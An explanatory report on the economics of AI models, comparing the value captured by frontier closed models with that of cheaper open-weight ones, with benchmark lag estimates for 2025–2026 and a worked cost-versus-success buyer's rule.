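# Does the value of advanced AI stay with the most capable models or spread to cheaper and open ones?

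## What value and frontier mean here

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable artificial intelligence systems and charge for their use. Other developers publish systems that anyone can download, which are usually somewhat weaker and much cheaper to run. Both kinds write software, answer questions and analyse documents, and increasingly they carry out long tasks with little supervision. Economists and investors disagree about whether the gains will go to the makers of the best systems, the companies that supply them with chips and computing, or the people and organisations that use them. Part of the disagreement arises because "value" and "frontier" each have several meanings.

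### How a model earns money

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A language model takes in text and produces text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training on huge quantities of text until the output becomes useful. Training the most capable models takes thousands of high-performance chips running for weeks or months on billions or trillions of tokens, according to the economists Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. A token is a word or part of a word, and the industry measures both training data and sales in tokens.

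A developer pays to train a model once, no matter how many people use it. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce an answer, costs money every time.

Most businesses buy inference through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software send text to another company's model and receive the reply. The bill depends on the number of tokens. In November 2025, according to Nagle and Yue, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens of input to GPT-5 and $10 per million tokens of output. A job that sent the model two million tokens of a company's files and got 250,000 tokens back would have cost $5, half for input and half for output.

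The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, though. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. It also warns that AI agents, programs that work through many steps on their own, use so many more tokens per task that the effective cost of using AI may be rising.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses Cursor, a coding tool, as its example of an application firm. Cursor combined models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. When a programmer paid for Cursor in 2025, Cursor in turn paid the model developers for inference. The model developers paid cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing. The cloud companies bought chips, mostly from Nvidia, which had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the main type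 of AI chip, in 2023. The OECD counts five layers in the industry: chips, cloud infrastructure, data, models and applications.

A company can operate in several of these layers. OpenAI makes models and sells the public ChatGPT, an application built on them. Google makes models, runs a cloud business and designs some of its own chips, so a customer's payment can pass through several layers without leaving the company. When a model is downloadable, its developer may receive nothing from customers who use it. Firms such as Together AI and Groq run models that other companies trained, charge customers for the computing, and compete with one another on speed and price. Some developers also compete for that business, such as Alibaba, which publishes model weights and charges companies for running those models on its own cloud.

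### Two ways of being cheaper

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date. A model that led the field in spring can be behind the frontier by autumn because better models have come out.

Customers can use a closed model only through its maker or the maker's partners, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so an outsider can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly, and it deals specifically with open-weight models that approach or match the frontier. Whether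 a model is open therefore doesn't determine whether it is near the frontier, and some closed models are out of date.

The distance between open and closed models is usually measured as a lag or a capability gap. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in test score between the best open and closed models on the same date. Neither measure accounts for price. Nagle and Yue found that open models caught up within three to six months on the tests they followed, while closed models cost six times as much on average.

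A buyer who finds the frontier too expensive can use an older closed model or an open one. The maker of a closed model can raise its price, or retire it and give its chips to a newer model. If the model is retired, customers who built and tested their software around it have to redo that work. The developer of an open model can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues describe the release of weights as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can't restrict access to a model or roll back its release after publishing the weights.

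Owners of a downloaded copy still need somewhere to run it, and the largest open models require a lot of computing power and some expertise. Owners who rent that computing power from a host can face a price rise too, but they can switch, since other hosts can offer the identical model. They aren't entitled to improvements either, and their copy won't become more capable unless someone trains it further.

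### Value created and value kept

Suppose a job is worth $100 to a firm, and a model does it for $5, of which $3 goes to computing. The firm is $95 better off. Economists call that gain surplus, the value a buyer gets from a purchase beyond the price paid. The $5 is revenue for the model's maker, and the $3 is revenue for a cloud company, which has to pay for electricity and chips. The maker has $2 left to pay its researchers, its sales staff and the training of its next model. Its profit is what remains after all these expenses, and it can be negative. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites operating losses at Anthropic of more than $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

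If supplying the computing used up $2 of real resources, the job created $98 of value, before anyone's overheads. The firm kept $95 of it, the maker $2 and the cloud company $1. Value capture is the part a party keeps, as profit or surplus. The maker captures about 2% of the value here, even though its product works perfectly. Its revenue, the number that usually makes the news, doesn't measure the firm's $95.

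The $95 also overstates what the model adds if an employee would otherwise have done the job for $40. The firm could already have had most of that gain, so the model saves it $35. If its competitors buy the same model and cut their prices, the firm may have to pass that saving on to its customers. Peterson therefore asks how the gains are divided among model providers, the firms and workers that use the models or lose work to them, and consumers.

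The frontier premium is the extra worth of the best model over the best cheap or open alternative for a given use. Say a job is worth $100 to a firm when the frontier model does it. An open model does the job for $1, but its mistakes reduce the worth of the result to $90. The premium is $10. Because the firm comes out $89 ahead with the open model, it will pay at most $11 for the frontier model. If the open model does the job equally well, the premium is zero and the frontier maker has trouble charging much more than $1. The premium depends on the use as much as on the model. The same two models might be worth the same for summarising an email but differ by thousands of dollars for finding a fault in a bank's software.

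All of this concerns economic value, and a model that does a job for one firm can still do it when a second firm buys the same model. Security value, the worth of a capability for attack, defence or intelligence, depends much more on who else has it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could find flaws in existing software and combine them into sophisticated attacks. Fortune (2026) reported in late May that the company had until then admitted only selected users, so that they could find and patch the holes in their own software. Early access mainly gave these users time, which would have helped far less if attackers had received the model on the same day. Rival governments can use the same open weights, but the weights still have security value because, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues, a government can adapt them on classified data and deploy the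 result without a commercial vendor.

### Why inventors often lose the profit

The idea that a technology's maker may keep very little of its value is much older than language models. The standard account is the economist David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), which proposed a model of who profits from an innovation. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the CAT scanner. The British company EMI developed the scanner from the research of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business. General Electric and Technicare had taken its place. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue.

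The scanner was sound, but competitors could take one apart and copy its essential features, and the law gave EMI limited protection. Hospitals also needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and they wanted a supplier with a reputation in medical equipment. General Electric and Technicare already had all of that. Teece calls these complementary assets, meaning whatever else an invention needs to earn money.

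Teece argued that if an invention is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build, buy or rent the complementary assets and will probably do well. If it is easy to copy, success depends on access to those assets, and the profit tends to go to whoever controls the scarce and specialised ones. Owners of ordinary assets, such as a factory that could make any running shoe, have little leverage because an inventor can use someone else's. In the rare case where established firms have an airtight monopoly over the specialised assets and the invention has weak protection, he thought all the profit could conceivably go to them.

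In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) extended the argument to technologies that many industries build on, and gave AI as an example. He judged that the pioneers of such technologies can typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value because so much of it spills over to others.

It is not clear that this applies to the makers of frontier models. Large cloud and software companies do own many of the complementary assets (customers, data, computing and trust). But a closed model may be harder to copy than EMI's scanner, which a competitor could buy and dismantle, because the model's weights stay on servers that the maker or its partners control. This protection is partial, since competitors can still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method known as distillation. Teece also noted in 2018 that his original article dealt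 with a single, self-contained innovation. AI companies replace their product every few months, so an imitator who has caught up may have caught up with the last generation. That helps the leader only if customers will pay for the newest capability. If last year's model is good enough for them, Teece's pessimism about inventors looks about right.

### Two expectations from 2023

Two documents that became public within a month of each other in 2023 set out the opposing expectations plainly. One was a pitch deck that Anthropic used to seek $300 million from investors at a valuation of $4.1 billion. AIwire (2023), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, quoted the deck's forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company raising money has an incentive to make such a forecast, but there are serious reasons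 it could come true. Training is a large cost that a company cannot recover if it fails, and the firm with the most customers can spread that cost most thinly. Using a model generates data for improving it, and a capable enough model can help build its successor. The OECD lists all of these among the features of the model market that could let a few firms entrench their position.

The other document was an internal Google memo arguing that leaders in AI would have no lasting advantage. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published the leaked text in their industry newsletter, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, reported that Luke Sernau wrote the memo and that it circulated inside Google in early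 April. A moat, as the investor Warren Buffett uses the term, is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors.

Sernau's evidence came from a few weeks of work by hobbyists and university groups, who had been adapting Meta's LLaMA model since its weights leaked at the beginning of March. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model through a small set of added numbers instead of retraining all of it. Training a version called Vicuna cost $300. Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100, and users in a comparison preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half of the time. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones of comparable quality existed, and that Google should give up some control and learn from the outsiders.

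Sernau was right that imitation had become cheap, but his examples depended on somebody else's expensive work. Vicuna's developers started from weights that Meta had paid to train and improved them using people's conversations with ChatGPT. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. The episode showed that a small team could get close to an existing model for a few hundred dollars, but not that it could keep up with a leader that kept spending.

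Even if Sernau was right about models, users would not necessarily keep the gains. Teece's reasoning implies that when anyone can copy a model, the profit goes to whoever owns the next scarce resource, which could as easily be a chipmaker as a customer.

Some researchers saw a split market from the start. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) described a few producers at the frontier and a competitive field behind them with many open models. Nearly three years after the memo, *State of AI* (2026) found a similar split in 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Closed models were taking the high-value tasks and open ones the cheap, high-volume work, and even drastic price differences shifted only part of the demand.

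## How far open models trail the best closed ones

How far customers can replace closed models with open ones depends partly on how closely the open ones trail the best closed ones. Estimates of that gap for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Months and points

Every estimate starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. An index combines several benchmarks into one number. An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. The capability gap is the difference between an open model's score and a closed model's.

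In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, 9 points higher than GLM-5.2.

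Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Fable 5 had taken first place on 9 June with a four-point lead. If Anthropic had held it back until the autumn, the best closed score would have been 56 and the gap 5 points. The lag would still have been 3.4 months, because it measures how long closed models had been at GLM-5.2's level and doesn't count any higher scores.

The lag also grows by a day every day and falls only when a stronger open model comes out. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached an equal score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Estimates based on release dates, such as the 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, measure the lag at its lowest points, so they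 are lower than averages over every day.

All of these figures measure past gaps. A firm deciding whether to wait for a free equivalent of today's best closed model wants to know how long the wait will be, and nobody can measure that until an open model matches that model.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and developers move on to harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models have taken different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a method of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

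Epoch gives each model a number for its capability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, for how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score is roughly σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through a third model tested on benchmarks from both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

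In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long the best open models took to match each score the best closed models had reached since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch described as around three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The best open model scored 7 points below the best closed one on average, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

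Epoch AI next compared open and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Each time, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch's estimate of the lag depends on how it defines catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed leader in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than six months behind by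 the end of May. But the two models' confidence intervals, 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, overlap so much that the 5% rule may well treat them as level. The 5% rule favors open models, and it favors them more when the data are noisier.

This explains most of an apparent contradiction in Epoch's figures. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap takes nearly seven months to cover, much longer than the reported lag of four months but close to the strict measure of six. The figures needn't match exactly, because the best score jumps when new models come out.

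The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models lost ground. The three-month figure averages over score levels across nearly three years, and the four-month figure averages over days across five months. Four months is also well inside the earlier confidence interval. The scale changed too. In the October table, OpenAI's o3 scored 144 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 150. By May, with more results in the calculation, o3 had risen to 147 while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The gap between these two models shrank from 6 points to 3, so a change from 7 points to 8 means little.

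### Public and private tests

Epoch acknowledges that its May estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. The resulting score partly reflects preparation for the test.

The choice of tests can change a model's estimated lag by months, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb estimated that it was 2.2 months behind the best closed models, the smallest lag on record at the time. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report also implied a lag of about two months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

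CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and gave each subject equal weight. Its statistical model resembles Epoch's but has no slope, so the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

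The percentages of tasks solved on six of the nine tests show where that difference comes from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; partly private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
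| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

On the science and mathematics tests, all three models scored near the maximum, and the DeepSeek model beat Opus 4.6 on one. But on the first three tests it trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have misreported its scores, since CAISI reproduced its GPQA-Diamond result. However, the tests in DeepSeek's report didn't cover most of the model's weak areas. CAISI says it committed to its own set of tests before seeing the results.

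An eight-month gap may still be too high an estimate for open models in general. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked two other open models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, slightly above DeepSeek V4 Pro at the end of April. Under CAISI's weighting, two-fifths of the result also came from one hacking benchmark and one set of puzzles, and the DeepSeek model did badly on both. CAISI estimated the model's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

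A broader comparison of 17 benchmarks gave similar numbers. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold, usually set at every 5%, and an open model crossing the same one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each. By this measure, based on about 110 such lags, open models in 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

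Training on public questions probably explains only part of the difference. The private benchmarks included all three reasoning tests, so the subject may also matter. People who run private benchmarks often use an outside host for open models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which may have helped closed models reach thresholds early. These effects would make the private lag look too long, while training on public tests makes the public lag look too short. Epoch's strict figure of six months lies between the two and is probably the best single guess for the spring of 2026.

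Artificial Analysis has since changed its index in response to the same problem. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), version 5, which came out on 28 October, puts 60% of the weight on private test sets or hidden answers. Under the previous version the best open model had been 3 points behind the leader. Under the new one it was 12 behind. The table gives the highest scores on four dates in 2026, each under the version then in use:

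| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 June | GLM-5.2, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| 17 July | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| 28 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |

The rows do not form a trend, partly because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, but its score must have dropped below 51 after the change, because GLM-5.2 had beaten every earlier open model when it scored 51. Raschka (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions for this reason. Moonshot also hadn't yet published the weights of its two models on the July and October dates, and without Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open score in October was 32. The jump from 3 points to 12 can't be attributed to cheating on public tests alone, because version 5 also gives more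 weight to long practical tasks.

### Eras of benchmarks

In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against fitting a single trend line to all these years. A benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day, they say, but developers then work on it until the scores bunch together and people lose interest. The researchers therefore split the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose tests typical of each. For each era, they measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model.

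In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the agentic era, which began in late 2025, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

The objection to a single set of tests is sound, and Epoch's index only partly meets it, because it assumes that one number can describe a model's capability in every period. The claim that the lag halved is less convincing, because there have been only three eras and a fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of half. The lag is also measured only until an open model matches the model that opened the era, and the leaders have moved on by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days in the agentic era, while frontier releases came every 120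 days in the era before. A lag of 8.5 months was therefore about two releases at the older pace, while at the newer pace 4.8 months is nearly three releases and six months is more than three. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and made much the same point: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests. They still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work.

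### What the scores miss

Developers' self-reported scores affect the older figures most. Epoch AI relies on them for some benchmarks in the index, including GSM8K and MMLU, which date from the first years of language models. Epoch also runs its own tests and collects independent results, so one developer choosing flattering benchmarks should affect the figures for 2026 less than those for 2023.

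Unreleased closed models are harder to correct for. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and they estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add those 114 days to a four-month lag, making it nearly eight months. But open developers also hold their models before publishing the weights, so only the difference between the two delays should be added, and outsiders rarely know either one. Customers can ignore these delays because they can't buy unreleased models. The delays matter more to anyone judging how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

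An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind in October, but it led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

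A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it computes before it answers. ITHome reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on the index at its highest setting than at its lowest. That is nearly twice the gap between the best open and closed models.

The best open model is also too large for most people to run themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* (2026) cited figures from the software nonprofit Mozilla showing that, in September, the best open model that fit on one server was about 10 points below the top score, and the best that fit on a single chip was about 23 points below. The gap is therefore much larger than the headline figures suggest for people who want to run open models on their own hardware.

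### The lag in December 2026

The latest figures come from Raschka, who used a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which covers models since November 2022 and follows Epoch's approach. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and a lag of 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and a lag of 177 days. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

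In June, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to open models' shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He didn't believe the forecast, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, their average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Coding accounted for much of the apparent catching up. Its lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests grew moderately. On 3 December, the best open model was still about three months behind.

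Mozilla's estimate can be extrapolated in a similar way. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The larger problem is that such rates rarely hold, and Dborin's line had also looked reliable.

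Release-day lags show no steady trend. Raschka's figures are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Longer series show opposite trends. According to yaroslavvb, the lag on the Intelligence Index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to 2 to 3.5 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Both can be right if open developers caught up on coding and public tests but fell further behind on private tests and other subjects, which is the pattern in Dborin's data.

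The lag seems to have been roughly stable since 2024. On its release day, the strongest open model is about three months behind the best closed models on measures more favorable to open models, and about six to eight months behind on private or harder tests. It is fairly certain that the best open models have stayed behind, by months rather than years. It is much less certain whether the lag is growing or shrinking, because a single release can halve it and a single change of tests can quadruple the gap in points.

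Even if open models stay the same number of months behind, the capability gap widens when closed models improve faster. On the Progress Index, closed models rose by about 14 points in the 84 days between the releases of Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and by about 31 points in the next 93 days. An open model about three months behind therefore trailed by roughly twice as many points in December as it would have at the end of the summer.

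## When a cheaper or older model is good enough

An open model that trails the frontier by three months may do a particular job well enough, or it may fail so often that it costs its user more than it saves. Which happens depends on how often it and the frontier model succeed at the job, and how much a success or failure matters to the buyer.

### The buyer's rule

Suppose a correct result is worth V dollars to a buyer, and a wrong one costs L dollars in repairs, wasted time or lost customers. The frontier model succeeds with probability P and costs C per attempt, while the cheaper model succeeds with probability p and costs c. The buyer's expected gain from the frontier model is P × V − (1 − P) × L − C, which rearranges to P × (V + L) − L − C. The expected gain from the cheaper model has the same form. Subtracting one from the other cancels the lone L, so the frontier model is the better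 purchase when

(P − p) × (V + L) > C − c

The stake, V + L, is the value of success plus the loss from failure. The left side is the frontier premium for this one task, and the right side is the extra cost of using the frontier model.

In July 2026, the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2.75 with Claude Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, according to Hindustan Times. If, for illustration, Fable succeeded 80% of the time and DeepSeek 60%, Fable would be worth the extra $2.71 only on tasks where succeeding rather than failing is worth more than $13.55 ($2.71 divided by 0.2, the difference in success rates).

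Drafting a product description might be worth $5, and a failure might cost $1 of somebody's time. The stake is $6 and the premium is $1.20, so the buyer should use DeepSeek. If a software fix is worth $50 and a bad one costs $30 to undo, the premium is $16 and Fable is the better buy. The $13.55 threshold is low for office work, since it is less than the cost of 14 minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour.

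The break-even stake depends heavily on the gap between the two models' success rates. If Fable succeeded 60% of the time and DeepSeek 10%, it would be $5.42. At 95% and 90% it would be $54.20, and at 99% and 98%, $271. Once the cheaper model succeeds 98% of the time, no future model can beat it by more than two percentage points, so the break-even stake can't fall below $135.50 at the same difference in cost.

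In the US government's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5's success rate was 6 percentage points higher on science questions and 34 points higher on rewriting software in another language. If GPT-5.5 cost $2.71 more per task, it would be worth the extra money only when a success was worth more than about $45 for the science questions or $8 for the software.

Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, used IQ to make the same point. He argued in November that for a job requiring an IQ of 120, each step up to that level brings very large returns, while going from 120 to 150 may bring little. He thought accounting might be such a job (Freedom Bunker, *It's Very Clear In The Data*, 2026).

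Most buyers have more than two options. Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task in July. If it succeeded 75% of the time, DeepSeek would be the best choice for stakes below about $6, Kimi K3 between $6 and $36, and Fable only above $36. A good mid-priced model would therefore raise the stakes at which the best model is worth its price from $13.55 to $36.

Buyers can also try the cheap model first and send only its failures to the expensive one, provided they can tell when it has failed. Running DeepSeek on every task, and Fable on the 40% that DeepSeek gets wrong, costs $0.04 + 0.4 × $2.75 = $1.14 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable alone. If Fable can do every task DeepSeek can, the success rate is still 80%, the same as with Fable alone. The method saves money if checking an answer costs less than the $1.61 difference. Automated tests can check many software changes for almost nothing, but only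 a lawyer can check a legal opinion, and an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than running Fable.

### Long tasks

Differences in accuracy that look trivial on a short task can determine whether a long one succeeds. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and the better model costs three cents more per step. If any mistake ruins the job and mistakes are independent across steps, a job of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ for the better model and 0.98ⁿ for the weaker one.

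| Steps | Better model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Difference in points | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 | $3.00 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 | $3.44 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 | $6.23 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 | $12.85 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 | $51.55 |

A 50-step job involves fifty times as much work as a one-step job, but its break-even stake is only twice as high. If the value of a job grows roughly with its length, the better model can be worth its higher price on long jobs even when it isn't on short ones. The gap between the two models' success rates peaks at 25 percentage points, at around 70 steps. At 200 steps both models fail so often that the buyer would do better to split the job and check each part.

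Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so success probably falls more slowly than this. But a stronger model may also be better at catching its mistakes, which would widen the gap between models again. According to Hindustan Times, Mozilla found in 2026 that open models still trailed in reasoning and complex agentic work, while users widely regarded them as "good enough" for many other tasks. This is roughly the split we would expect from the buyer's rule.

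### What buyers chose in 2025

Three studies of the OpenRouter marketplace tracked which models people bought. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched OpenRouter's public data on prices and use to the models' Artificial Analysis scores. They added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud showing which models each firm used between July 2023 and June 2025.

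Across 152 models, open ones were 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same score. Yet the open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only temporarily, from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and back to 25% by December, which suggests that buyers care about more than scores and prices. Demirer and colleagues describe the share as consistently below 30%, but their own data show it above that in the summer.

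Most buyers weren't using the best closed models either. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on an index from 0 to 1, but half of all tokens went through models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% through models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programming had the highest average score, 0.51, followed by science at 0.47. Trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32. Programming's average is close to the frontier only by comparison with the other uses, though Demirer and colleagues describe it as close. That average may combine hard problems sent to top models with routine work sent to cheap ones.

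The prices fit the buyer's rule less well. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (moving a web page up the search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Mistakes in legal work can be expensive, so under the rule we would expect buyers to use better models for it. Perhaps the legal jobs on OpenRouter were low-stakes ones, such as sorting documents, or perhaps the buyers had not thought much about the cost of errors.

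Three of the four economists, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 that used only the OpenRouter data. They again estimated that open models were about 90% cheaper, and they found that demand for capability varied widely between uses.

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate buyers' preference for closed models in dollars. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue in their data. Demirer and colleagues found a larger share for open models that summer, probably in part because Nagle and Yue left out modified versions of models and looked at paid use.

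Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had chosen a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Moving all of those customers to the better open model would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the revenue passing through the platform. They scaled this up to the whole market, using a survey-based estimate that buyers would spend $35.1 billion on inference that year, and estimated possible savings of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size gave a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

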